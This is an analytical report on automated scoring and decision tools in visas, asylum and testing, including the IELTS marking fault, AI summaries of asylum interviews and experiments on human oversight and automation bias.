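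The first argument for remote testing is access. An applicant who lives a day's travel from the nearest centre may have to pay for transport and a hotel as well as the test, and pay again for a resit. The government also said, in a March 2026 answer published by UK Parliament, that it expects better value for money and stronger protection against fraud. Michael Lynas, who runs Duolingo in the UK and has an obvious interest in the outcome, makes a similar case in The PIE News' *UK government seeks “fully remote” HOELT test as tender process intensifies* (2025).

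Remote testing can make some kinds of fraud harder. The TOEIC cheating happened in supervised centres, with the help of the people who were supposed to prevent it. A remote provider can record every session and have staff in another country review the video, so bribing one invigilator is no longer enough to get a whole room of candidates through. The recordings could also help an honest candidate who is accused years later, as long as the provider keeps them and hands them over.

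But the candidate controls the room, which is hard to compensate for. The minister Lord Hanson promised two-stage identity checks, live monitoring of sessions, testers posing as candidates, and independent audits every year, after up to 15 months of trials (Hanson (2026), in *Home Office*). In April, Mike Tapp acknowledged in an answer on Parallel Parliament that AI tools and wearable devices pose new risks in remote settings, and said that bidders must show they can deal with them. The Home Office's requirements are not evidence that a supplier can meet them, and Tapp called the HOELT "one of the first" primarily remote language tests for a government (Tapp (2026), in *Visas*).

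The department could cheaply estimate how many visa applicants speak English below the level on their certificates. Many applicants already attend an appointment to give their fingerprints. The department could hold a short supervised conversation with a random sample of them and score it on the same scale as the test. Large gaps between the two scores would be a reason to go back to test centres before the contract had run for years.

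Stricter security also means more false accusations. Suppose 100,000 people take the test and 2 per cent cheat. A detector catches 90 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

| | Cheated | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Flagged | 1,800 | 980 |

About 35 per cent of the people the detector flags are innocent (980 out of 2,780). The TOEIC estimate also put the error rate at 1 per cent or less, but so many of those tests were fraudulent that honest candidates would have been only a small share of those flagged. When fewer candidates cheat, a much larger share of the people flagged by the same detector are innocent. A provider's claim of "99 per cent accuracy" is therefore almost no help in deciding whether the Home Office should refuse someone whom the software has flagged.

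### Sorting visa applications

Immigration departments also use software that scores the application instead of the applicant's English. From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated the risk of each visa application as green, amber or red, based partly on the applicant's nationality. Officers scrutinised red applications more closely than green ones.

A tool like this can produce evidence that seems to justify its ratings. For example, two nationalities might each submit 1,000 applications, of which officers ought to refuse 100. The tool rates the first nationality red, so officers check its applications carefully and refuse 90 of the 100. It rates the second green, so officers check quickly and refuse only 50. The recorded refusal rates are then 9 and 5 per cent. If the department uses those rates to update the ratings, the first nationality looks nearly twice as risky, although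 officers ought to have refused the same number from each.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool in court on these grounds. The Home Office did not accept the allegations, but it withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, and promised to redesign the process. As a result, no court has ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

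Canada chose a less risky design for its visitor visas. A model based partly on past decisions picks out straightforward applications and approves their eligibility automatically, but an officer still checks for security and criminal concerns. The model cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal, and any application it does not approve goes to an officer. Canada introduced the system in 2018 for applications from China and India and extended it in 2022 to all applications from outside the country.

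The worst direct result for an applicant is therefore a slower decision by a person. This protects applicants, but not completely. If past officers were too suspicious of some kinds of applicant, the model will seldom put them in the fast group, and they will keep waiting longer and facing more questions. An officer who knows that the easy cases have already gone may also be more suspicious of the rest.

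### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office now uses language models in asylum cases too. One tool summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and another answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the country the applicant fled. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All asylum caseworkers have had the summaries since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October by Open Rights Group, a British organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions.

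Open Rights Group based its report on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information requests. In the Home Office's pilot, 9 per cent of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the department removed them from the trial. Its specialists later checked 203 summaries from live use between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent, or about 45, failed this first review. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of the 56 summaries in a second review also failed.

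It is unclear what counted as a failure, or how the two reviews were related. If the second was a recheck of summaries already in doubt, the confirmed failure rate could be as low as 15 per cent (30 of 203), still well above the rate in the pilot. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the first-review failure rate for all summaries was probably between 17 and 28 per cent.

Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 203 of roughly 70,000 cases, or 0.3 per cent. That is a reasonable number for estimating the error rate, since the size of the total hardly affects the estimate's precision, but it gives applicants almost no protection. At a failure rate of 22 per cent, more than 15,000 summaries would have had serious faults, and the specialists would have seen about 45 of them. The country-information tool has no continuing check of this kind, and a minister confirmed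 in August that testing of it had ended.

The Home Office says that the tools assist caseworkers and that a person makes every decision. Its 2025 evaluation found that a summary saved about 23 minutes per case. Caseworkers can catch errors in a summary by checking the full transcript, but the time saving depends on their reading less of it, which makes them less likely to notice an omission such as a second arrest. The department has published no figures on how often caseworkers notice such omissions.

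Open Rights Group doubts the savings as well. Its analysis found that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could all explain these differences, so they are poor evidence that the tools slow caseworkers down, but they do undercut any claim that the tools have visibly sped up the system.

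Asylum applicants are in a weaker position than candidates for a language test such as IELTS, who see their scores and can resit. The Home Office does not tell asylum applicants that AI has summarised their interview, so they have no reason to ask for the summary and no chance to correct it before the decision. The group wants the department to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit, but the Home Office has no plans for an audit. The audit is more urgent than the suspension, and it should compare the decisions caseworkers reach from the summary with those they reach from the full transcript.

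## Keeping automated marking correct: the IELTS failure of 2023 to 2025

Between 24 August 2023 and 4 September 2025, the software that marks on-screen IELTS tests gave some candidates no mark for correct answers and others a mark for wrong ones. The fullest public account is Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026). Cambridge English, which develops the test, admitted all the breaches.

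The marking system used a fixed answer key and no machine learning, so a university that asked IELTS only about its use of AI would not have learned about this risk.

### The two faults

In an on-screen listening or reading test, a cloud platform holds the questions and sends the candidate's responses and the answer key to a separate marking system, which sends back the marks. The platform then works out the result. The errors arose as data passed between the two systems, and they affected four types of "gap match" question, in which candidates fill blanks in a sentence with words from a list.

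One fault put the answer keys in the wrong order. If the right words for three gaps are "copper", "timber" and "wool", but the marking system has "timber", "copper", "wool", a candidate who fills every gap correctly gets one mark out of three, while a candidate who confuses copper with timber gets all three. Most of the later corrections were upward, probably because the fault lowered the marks of everyone who knew the answers and raised only the marks of people who made that particular mistake.

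The other fault concerned accents, umlauts and similar signs. IELTS doesn't test punctuation in listening and reading, so a candidate who types "hôtel" for "hotel" should still get the mark, but in some circumstances the program gave zero. People used to writing French or Vietnamese may be more likely to type such signs, but Ofqual published no breakdown by first language.

### Why nobody noticed for two years

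Cambridge English commissioned an independent audit, which traced the causes to changes made under a modernisation programme that began in June 2019. Cambridge English accepted that it had introduced new developments without adequate testing, documentation, resources or analysis of what they had to do. It discovered the errors only in September 2025, when it fixed its error monitoring. Ofqual does not explain what the monitoring had been missing.

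Candidates had little chance of finding the fault themselves. One student in Hanoi told VietNamNet (*IELTS test scores unexpectedly revised for many Vietnamese candidates*) that her first reading score, 7.0, had made her doubt her reading ability. She had no list of her marked answers to check, and the score was later raised to 8.0. Some candidates paid for a re-mark or retook a single skill, and Cambridge English later refunded them. Ofqual doesn't report what those re-marks found, but any that used the same misordered key would have produced the same wrong score.

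Score users were no better placed to notice the errors, because half a band in reading is too small a difference for a lecturer to see. But a lecturer can notice a student who can barely follow a seminar. In December 2025, for example, Ofqual fined Pearson £750,000 for allowing malpractice in its English test, after universities complained that students' English did not match their scores, according to Times Higher Education's *IELTS test provider fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026).

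### How many results were wrong

| | Number |
|---|---|
| IELTS tests taken in the period | 7,786,614 |
| Tests with a wrong mark | 93,865 |
| Tests with a wrong band for a skill or overall | 63,216 |
| People with a wrong result | 62,794 |
| Overall bands corrected | 21,717 |
| – raised | 20,602 |
| – lowered | 1,115 |
| Tests whose CEFR level changed | 2,740 |

The penalty notice gives 93,865 as a number of tests. Ofqual's press release calls them "responses", but one test can contain several wrongly marked responses. In 30,649 of these tests, the wrong marks did not change any band.

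IELTS told candidates that more than 99 per cent of tests were unaffected. That is true of the results, but about 1.2 per cent of tests had a wrong mark. The total of 7.8 million tests appears to include paper tests, in which case the share among on-screen tests must have been higher.

Only about a third of the corrected tests got a new overall band, because that band is a rounded average of four skill scores and a change in one score often doesn't alter it. Such a change can still matter to an applicant who needs a minimum score in every skill. Thuy Nga reports in VietNamNet that, according to the IELTS partners, 58,867 tests had at least one skill score raised, 4,344 had one lowered, and five had changes in both directions.

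These figures do not support the alarm in the British press. TOEFL Resources' *IELTS screw up hits the press* quotes a Telegraph report that up to 80,000 people had received wrong results and that "many of them were given pass marks even though they had failed". About 7 per cent of the corrections were to scores that had been too high. Of the people affected, 1,108 had taken the UK visa version of the test, though some students get visas with an ordinary IELTS result that their university has accepted.

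The CEFR level changed for 279 of the 1,108 corrected tests in the visa version, or 25 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent of the other corrected tests. Ofqual does not explain the gap, and the two figures may be based on different ways of counting levels.

### Whether to lower an inflated score

On 26 September 2025 Cambridge English told Ofqual that it planned to raise every score that was too low, but to lower a score that was too high only where leaving it unchanged would do more harm than good. Ofqual was concerned about how Cambridge English had balanced these harms and replied that an awarding organisation should by default correct every wrong result. On 22 October, after also consulting immigration authorities, universities and bodies that license professionals, Cambridge English agreed to correct them all.

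The first plan has some merit, because someone whose overall band drops from 7.0 to 6.5 did nothing wrong and may have used the 7.0 to move to another country. But leaving an inflated score in place can harm other people, such as a nurse's patients, and the provider can't tell which inflated scores are harmless because it seldom knows what people used them for.

Ofqual was therefore right about the certificate, but that doesn't mean a university should remove a student who is passing her second year. Her coursework is better evidence of her English than a corrected reading score. Cambridge English gave some organisations the detailed change in marks behind a correction, so they could judge whether the person could still do what the job or course required.

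Cambridge English emailed the affected candidates on 12 and 13 November and 5 December, at least nine weeks after it reported the fault to Ofqual. Nobody had disputed the upward corrections. Sending those first might have helped people applying that autumn with scores that were too low.

### Correcting results that people had already used

Of the people offered a refund or a free resit, 26,246 received a refund and 1,145 took a resit, so at least 56 per cent of those affected got neither. Some of the refunds were for a re-mark or for retaking one skill. Few people had reason to want a resit, because the correction had already raised most people's scores.

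The correction came too late for some candidates. *IELTS candidates see scores changed months later* (Doan Hung, 2025) quotes a first-year student in Hanoi who said she missed her first-choice course because it required an overall score of 7.5 and she had 7.0. Eight months after the test, she learned that her reading score should have been 8.5, not 7.5, which raised her overall score to 7.5. An IELTS teacher told VietNamNet that some students had paid for more lessons and another test, and others had missed valuable scholarships.

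Cambridge English received 270 complaints and upheld 24. Of the 19 complaints about missed opportunities, it upheld and paid compensation for only two.

Cambridge English also asked immigration authorities in several countries about the effect on visas, and found four cases in which a wrong result had affected someone's eligibility. All four people resat the test and met the requirement. IELTS lists the four under UK visa tests in its own statement, so it is unclear how thoroughly anyone checked cases in countries such as Canada and Australia.

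Ofqual saw no evidence that other organisations' reliance on the wrong results caused serious harm, but it added that nobody can fully verify how much those organisations relied on them. The caveat deserves more weight than the finding, because many people who lost an offer in 2024 may never have connected it with an email they received in November 2025.

Vietnam is an example of how hard the consequences are to trace. More than 70 universities there converted IELTS scores into admission points in 2025, according to Le Nguyen and Duong Tam (2025) in *IELTS scoring glitch forces major Vietnam universities to recheck accepted students*. Several began rechecking the students they had admitted. Nguyen Xuan Hoan, the rector of HUIT, a university in Ho Chi Minh City, expected students with raised scores to come forward but thought it "much less certain" that the others would. The universities had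 not yet released any conclusions in late December, according to Khanh Linh (2025) in *Nearly 59,000 IELTS exams saw scores raised worldwide after technical error*.

A provider that logs which organisations looked up which results can send each one the relevant corrections instead of relying on students' honesty. Cambridge English's support staff helped organisations identify affected results they had verified. Most UK universities check certificates on the provider's website, so they would receive corrections, but an organisation that had accepted a printed certificate without checking it online would not.

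### The fine and the earlier promise

Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000, or about £14 for each person with a wrong result. The fine would have been higher without a settlement. Cambridge English had also spent more than £6 million remedying the failure and preventing another, and that expense probably gives other providers a stronger incentive to test their software than the fine does.

Ofqual imposed the fine partly because it had dealt with a similar problem before at the same organisation, then called Cambridge Assessment English. Ofqual's *CAE Undertaking* (2020) describes an audit that found "significant weaknesses" in every area of control it examined. Errors in marking keys were among Ofqual's concerns. In *Undertaking given by Cambridge Assessment English (CAE)* (2020), the organisation promised to complete an action plan by 30 June 2022 and provide a signed statement that it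 had done so. Ofqual reviewed the organisation's written report and closed the case on 6 December 2022, less than nine months before the new marking fault began.

Cambridge English has now given a second undertaking, which Ofqual (2026) published with the fine. Cambridge English must report progress every two months, review each phase of the work and sign a final statement by 30 October 2027. Ofqual can still do its own audits, but the undertaking again relies heavily on what the provider reports about itself. Ofqual will not publish the action plan, so a university that wants to know whether people now re-mark a sample of IELTS answers will have to ask.

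### A monitoring procedure

After every change to the software, a provider should test the whole process from the candidate's screen to the final result. For each version of the test, a member of staff should work out the answers from the question paper and enter them as a candidate would. The release should go ahead only if these answers get full marks. This would catch an answer key that always arrives in the wrong order. Testing the marking program alone would not, because the program would correctly apply whatever key it received. Staff should also enter answers with accents, swapped words and blanks, and check that each gets the mark the policy requires.

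Some faults appear only in live use, so the provider also needs to monitor the share of candidates marked correct on each question. Suppose 70 per cent normally fill a gap correctly and 10 per cent choose the word that belongs in the next gap. If the key swaps the two words for everyone, the share marked correct falls to 10 per cent. About two of the first 20 candidates would get the mark instead of 14, and the provider could withdraw the question that day.

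The same check is much weaker if the fault affects only one candidate in 83. The recorded share then falls from 70 to about 69.3 per cent. Chance alone moves the share by a typical amount of:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual share and n is the number of candidates. The drop would reach three standard errors, a reasonable threshold for an alarm, only after about 36,000 people had answered the question. Ofqual's figures don't show whether the IELTS fault had a large effect on a few questions or a small effect on many, so outsiders can't tell how quickly this check would have found it.

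A better way to find the second fault would have been to list the rejected answers that differ from the answer key only by an accent, which a person can read in minutes. The provider should also check whether strong candidates do worse on a question than weak ones, a common sign of a wrong key.

The last check is to re-mark a random sample of tests by hand. The chance that a sample of n tests contains at least one with a wrong mark is:

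P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of tests with a wrong mark, 93,865 / 7,786,614 or 0.01205. For a sample of 250 tests, P is 1 − 0.98795²⁵⁰, or 95 per cent. At 15 minutes a test, checking the sample takes about 63 hours.

IELTS candidates took roughly 320,000 tests a month. If the errors were spread evenly over the period, a monthly sample of 250 tests would probably have exposed the fault in the first month, and the chance of missing it two months in a row would have been about 0.2 per cent. The markers would have to work from the question paper and the marking policy, because the marking system's answer key might contain the same error.

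Clustered errors are harder to find when staff sample tests in batches, but not when they pick each test at random from all tests. Suppose the fault spoils every test in 1.2 per cent of test versions and none in the rest. If staff pick ten versions at random and check 25 tests from each, they have in effect made only ten random draws, and the chance of finding the fault drops to 11 per cent (1 − 0.98795¹⁰).

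Clustering can also help a provider that knows which question types to check. If only a tenth of tests contained the affected types, about 12 per cent of those tests had a wrong mark, and a sample of 24 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of including one. It is therefore worth sampling each question type separately. Sampling will still miss most very rare faults, since a sample of 250 has only a 2.5 per cent chance of catching an error that affects one test in 10,000.

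When a test has an answer key, a single wrong mark is enough to justify an investigation. Once staff understand the conditions that cause the error, they can search every stored test for those conditions and correct the marks exactly.

### An essay scorer in Massachusetts

A sample is harder to interpret when a program scores essays, because people and programs disagree about some essays even when nothing has gone wrong. Massachusetts uses a program trained on human scores to mark essays in its school tests. In 2025 the program gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state's education department, DESE, blamed a temporary technical issue.

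A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell spotted the problem in mid-July. The scores on two essays were off by one and two points, and a district official gave a third essay 6 out of 7 where the program had given it 0. The teacher could check the scores because DESE sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report anything that looks wrong.

DESE already had a far larger sample than the one proposed here for IELTS. According to its *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a trained person also scores 10 per cent of the essays in grades 3 to 8 and every essay in grade 10. With a random 10 per cent sample, human scorers should have seen about 140 of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays. Yet DESE learned of the fault during the period for reporting discrepancies.

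The most likely explanation is that nobody followed up individual disagreements between the human scorers and the program. An extra 140 large gaps among 75,000 double-scored essays would hardly change the average agreement. The Lowell official suggested that having people score 10 per cent of essays might be too little. That was enough to detect the fault, though a larger share would have protected more pupils. A cheaper improvement would be to have someone explain every gap of, say, three points or more and read every essay the program scores as zero.

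Requests for rescoring are a less reliable guide to a program's accuracy. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported that thousands of reading results improved after people rescored pupils' written answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), schools made 64,489 requests in spring 2026, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores, or about a fifth. A computer had originally graded 58 per cent of the raised scores and people the other 42 per cent.

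That is less damaging to the computer than it looks, because people review only a quarter of the scores. If the computer alone grades the rest, it accounts for a smaller share of the corrections than of the grading. But schools chose which scores to challenge, and they may have picked computer-graded and human-graded essays for different reasons. Texas could settle the matter by having people rescore a random sample of the essays that no school challenged.

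## Having people review automated scores

In Massachusetts, people scored many of the same essays as the program, but the fault went unnoticed until a teacher spotted it. Human involvement protects candidates only if someone's job allows them to catch the error. "Human oversight" can mean at least four jobs, and an organisation that promises it may be doing only one of them.

### Four jobs called human oversight

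| Job | What the person needs to see | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a response again | The response and the marking guide, without the first mark | As long as marking it the first time | To replace the mark |
| Reviewing one decision | The score, its known weaknesses and other evidence about the person | Enough to read that evidence | To depart from the score |
| Checking a sample | Responses picked at random, their marks and a record of software changes | Regular hours every month | To demand an explanation and a search for similar cases |
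| Stopping the system | Results for all candidates and reports of faults | Little until something goes wrong, then immediate attention | To hold back results, with another way of marking ready |

People often have one of these jobs without the authority or information it requires. A visa officer reviews each application but has no authority to depart from a language score. An asylum caseworker can decide the case but may rely on an AI summary instead of reading the full transcript. The power to stop a system is useless without good information, as when IELTS errors went undetected for two years.

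Checking a sample of scores does little for most candidates already marked unless the provider corrects their results, but it can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in a single case.

### People who followed biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. A marker might accept a low machine score for an essay she can see is good, or overlook a bad result because the software didn't flag it.

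In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran what was then the largest experiment on how people work with racially biased AI. They recruited people online in the United States and gave them five résumés for a job and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and club memberships signalled each candidate's race.

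Participants chose without advice in the first round. In the next three rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how strongly three real language models had favoured White candidates, and reversed it for some participants. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 rounds by 528 people.

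Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked both White candidates:

| AI's advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favours White candidates about three quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Always favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
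| Favours the other group about three quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the advice was completely biased, people resisted it only slightly. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were 44.6 per cent less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI always favoured the other group.

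However, the four qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant passing over a better one. Someone who can't choose between them might reasonably use a recommendation to break the tie. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that recruiters would accept an unsuitable person because an AI recommended them, but much better evidence that bias can survive the review of individual decisions. Each shortlist was defensible, and the bias became obvious only across many of them, so an employer would need to check a sample of shortlists to find it.

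Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" the AI bias that enters their decisions. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because reviewers who are warned about bias might do better than the participants, who did not know the study was about bias and had not been asked to look for it.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Their choices then went against common stereotypes about 13 per cent more often. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and the effect was on which candidates people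 chose for which jobs, not on how closely they followed the AI.

### People who ignored good advice

A warning did not help in an experiment by researchers at the European Commission. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Volunteers had spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose one volunteer from each of 12 pairs, as an employee or a borrower, and earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

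About a third of the professionals worked without AI. The others saw grades from either a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers explained the difference and warned people given the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow one model as the other, but followed neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

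The advice still changed who was successful. Professionals without AI favoured women. With the fair model they favoured neither sex, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. They therefore adopted some of the bias even though they ignored much of the useful advice. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

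The task was artificial, and a professional might reasonably doubt that a model could predict someone's arithmetic from their age and income. But managers have made the same mistake in real hiring. Those who overrode a job test chose people who left sooner. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Commission's study asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, without which few people can learn when to trust a score.

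### Review that helped

People review automated scores better when they have clear evidence that a score is wrong. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that other information contradicted, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Most people overrode the prediction, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

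In the second experiment, people were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment were not. They took part shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. An evaluation in 2020 found that they overrode many of the score's errors in real cases. They could compare the score with the report itself.

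In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested a task closer to exam marking. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on their own, from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, and could revise their marks. The researchers had deliberately changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the changes.

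When the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the markers' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 of a point after they saw them. The markers also tended to trust altered scores less. There was about a 77 per cent chance that they rated a randomly chosen altered score lower than a randomly chosen correct one.

The true improvement may be smaller. The researcher who decided the correct scores had read the AI's comments, so markers who moved towards the AI's score could seem to become more accurate. The study also had no comparison group of markers who reviewed their scores without the AI. And the markers gave their own scores before seeing the AI's, so the result is weak evidence about markers who see the AI's score first. A test provider could measure the effect of seeing it first by hiding the AI's score from a random half of its markers.

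### When review adds errors

Even a reviewer who catches many mistakes can make the results worse overall. Suppose a machine passes or fails 10,000 candidates and gets 10 per cent of the results wrong. Reviewers look at every result. They correct 30 per cent of the machine's errors, but they also overturn some results that were right:

| | Reviewers overturn 2% of correct results | Reviewers overturn 5% of correct results |
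|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 700 | 700 |
| Correct results overturned | 180 | 450 |
| Total wrong results | 880 | 1,150 |
| Error rate | 8.8% | 11.5% |

In general, the error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces the number of wrong results only if w is below ce / (1 − e), where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w is the share of correct results that they wrongly overturn. In this example, w must be below 3.3 per cent. At five minutes a case, the more careful reviewers take 833 hours to reduce the number of wrong results by 120, or about seven hours for each.

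Review becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. Suppose the machine gets 200 of 10,000 results wrong, and reviewers correct 30 per cent of its errors but overturn 2 per cent of its correct results. They fix 60 errors and introduce 196 new ones, which raises the error rate from 2 per cent to about 3.4 per cent.

A provider can tell whether its reviewers help by checking how many of their changes were right, without knowing the machine's error rate. If fewer than half were right, the reviewers are adding more errors than they remove. The more careful reviewers changed 480 results, and 300 of those changes (63 per cent) were right. The others changed 750, and only 40 per cent of the changes were right. To estimate this share, a provider could have an independent marker re-mark a random sample of changed results without seeing either earlier result.

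### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a computer, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research has found that they cannot. People accept bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. Explanations can make them trust wrong answers more, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

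Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful. Because oversight sounds like a safeguard, officials and the public may accept a system they would otherwise reject. Oversight also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who use it. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

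The same thing could happen in admissions. Martin reports that speakers at Pearson's event wanted universities to keep humans accountable for decisions. Holding someone accountable is fair only if they had some control over the error. An admissions officer who sees a certificate for two minutes should not take the blame for a faulty essay score, but the people who decided to accept the test should have to explain what evidence they relied on.

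Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval. In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) similarly proposed testing whether oversight works and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm.

One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, notes that legal scholars often value human oversight as a way to preserve people's autonomy. An asylum applicant may reasonably want a person to hear her account even if a computer would make no more mistakes. This is a good reason to keep people involved in such decisions, but it doesn't make reviewers better at catching errors. This reason is also weaker for a listening test, where a candidate mainly wants the right mark.

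Another reply is that reviewers can do better than the average study implies. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County caught real errors, as Green acknowledges, and he calls for more research on better designs. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the résumé experiment, told the University of Washington that people who use AI have agency and should think critically. But she did not want to put all the responsibility on them, and said that developers and policymakers must also act, which is close to Green's view.

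Green's argument is also weaker for marking than for prediction. He points out that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one. A marker can read the essay, and anyone with the question paper can see that "copper" was the right answer, whereas a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will be arrested again. Green's criticism applies most strongly to hiring scores and visa risk ratings, and least to re-marking a response from scratch.

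He also argues that if officials trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it. That is right if the tool is unnecessary, but a university still has to assess applicants' English somehow, and human markers make mistakes too. It should therefore compare the automated test, with human review, to the best available alternative.

### Designs that may do better

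The next table extends the invented example, in which a machine gets 1,000 of 10,000 results wrong. It assumes that the software can flag a fifth of cases as uncertain, and that these contain 600 of the errors. In the last two rows, the first human marker doesn't see the machine's result, and if the two disagree, another person decides the result. Human markers working this way are also wrong 10 per cent of the time.

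| Design | Times a person reads a response | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers see the machine's result in every case | 10,000 | 880 |
| Reviewers see the machine's result in the uncertain fifth | 2,000 | 848 |
| People mark every response without seeing the machine's result | 11,000–11,800 | 280–600 |
| People mark the uncertain fifth without seeing the machine's result | About 2,400–2,700 | About 530–740 |

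The lower error counts assume that human and machine errors are unrelated. The higher ones assume that the first human marker also makes half of the machine's errors, which is plausible if the machine learned from human marks. The figures may still be optimistic, because the responses that markers disagree about are likely to be harder than average.

#### Marking before seeing the machine's mark

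Reviewers who give a mark before seeing the machine's have to confront any difference between the two. Green cites experiments in which people and an algorithm together did better when the people were asked for a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The EduPanel markers also worked in this order, but there was no comparison group, so their results don't show that the order helped.

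The drawback is that every response takes as long to mark as it would without a machine. For most tests it makes more sense to mark only uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest this way.

#### Sending uncertain cases to people

This design saves most of the reviewers' time. But if the uncertain fifth contained no more errors than any other fifth, reviewers who saw the machine's results would reduce wrong results only from 1,000 to 976.

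Dong and colleagues adapted their procedure from a system for labelling text in which a language model proposes labels, a second program rates their quality and people redo the doubtful ones. This is evidence that the arrangement is practical, but it doesn't show that it is accurate enough for a visa test. A provider should publish the error rate among the cases that people don't review. Faults like the one in IELTS are particularly dangerous because nothing would lead a program that matches answers to a misordered key to flag its scores as doubtful.

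#### Planting known errors

A provider can slip responses with deliberately wrong marks into a reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer corrects. It should also include responses it knows are marked correctly, to measure how often the reviewer wrongly overturns a mark. The planted cases must not affect any real candidate's result.

EduPanel is direct evidence that this kind of test is workable, though it used only 26 valid planted errors. Those errors were also easier to spot than many real ones, because EduPanel excluded cases where the experts' views were unclear. A provider should plant errors like those its software has made.

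Estimating how often reviewers catch errors requires enough planted errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50, the estimated rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could easily be from about 17 to 43 per cent. If the reviewer catches 60 of 200, the range narrows to about 24 to 36 per cent. Measuring a whole team will usually be more practical than measuring each reviewer.

#### Recording disagreements

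Green found policy guidance that treats a decision as effectively automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But frequent disagreement is a poor sign of careful review. In the invented example, one team of reviewers lowered the error rate by changing 4.8 per cent of results, and another raised it by changing 7.5 per cent, so a regulator who counted only disagreements would prefer the team that raised the error rate.

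Recording why reviewers override scores is more useful. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides to detect bias and improve the AI. If reviewers keep raising marks for answers with accents, the software may have a fault. If they mostly raise marks for candidates from one country, either the machine or the reviewers may be biased, and someone should re-mark those responses without knowing the candidates' countries.

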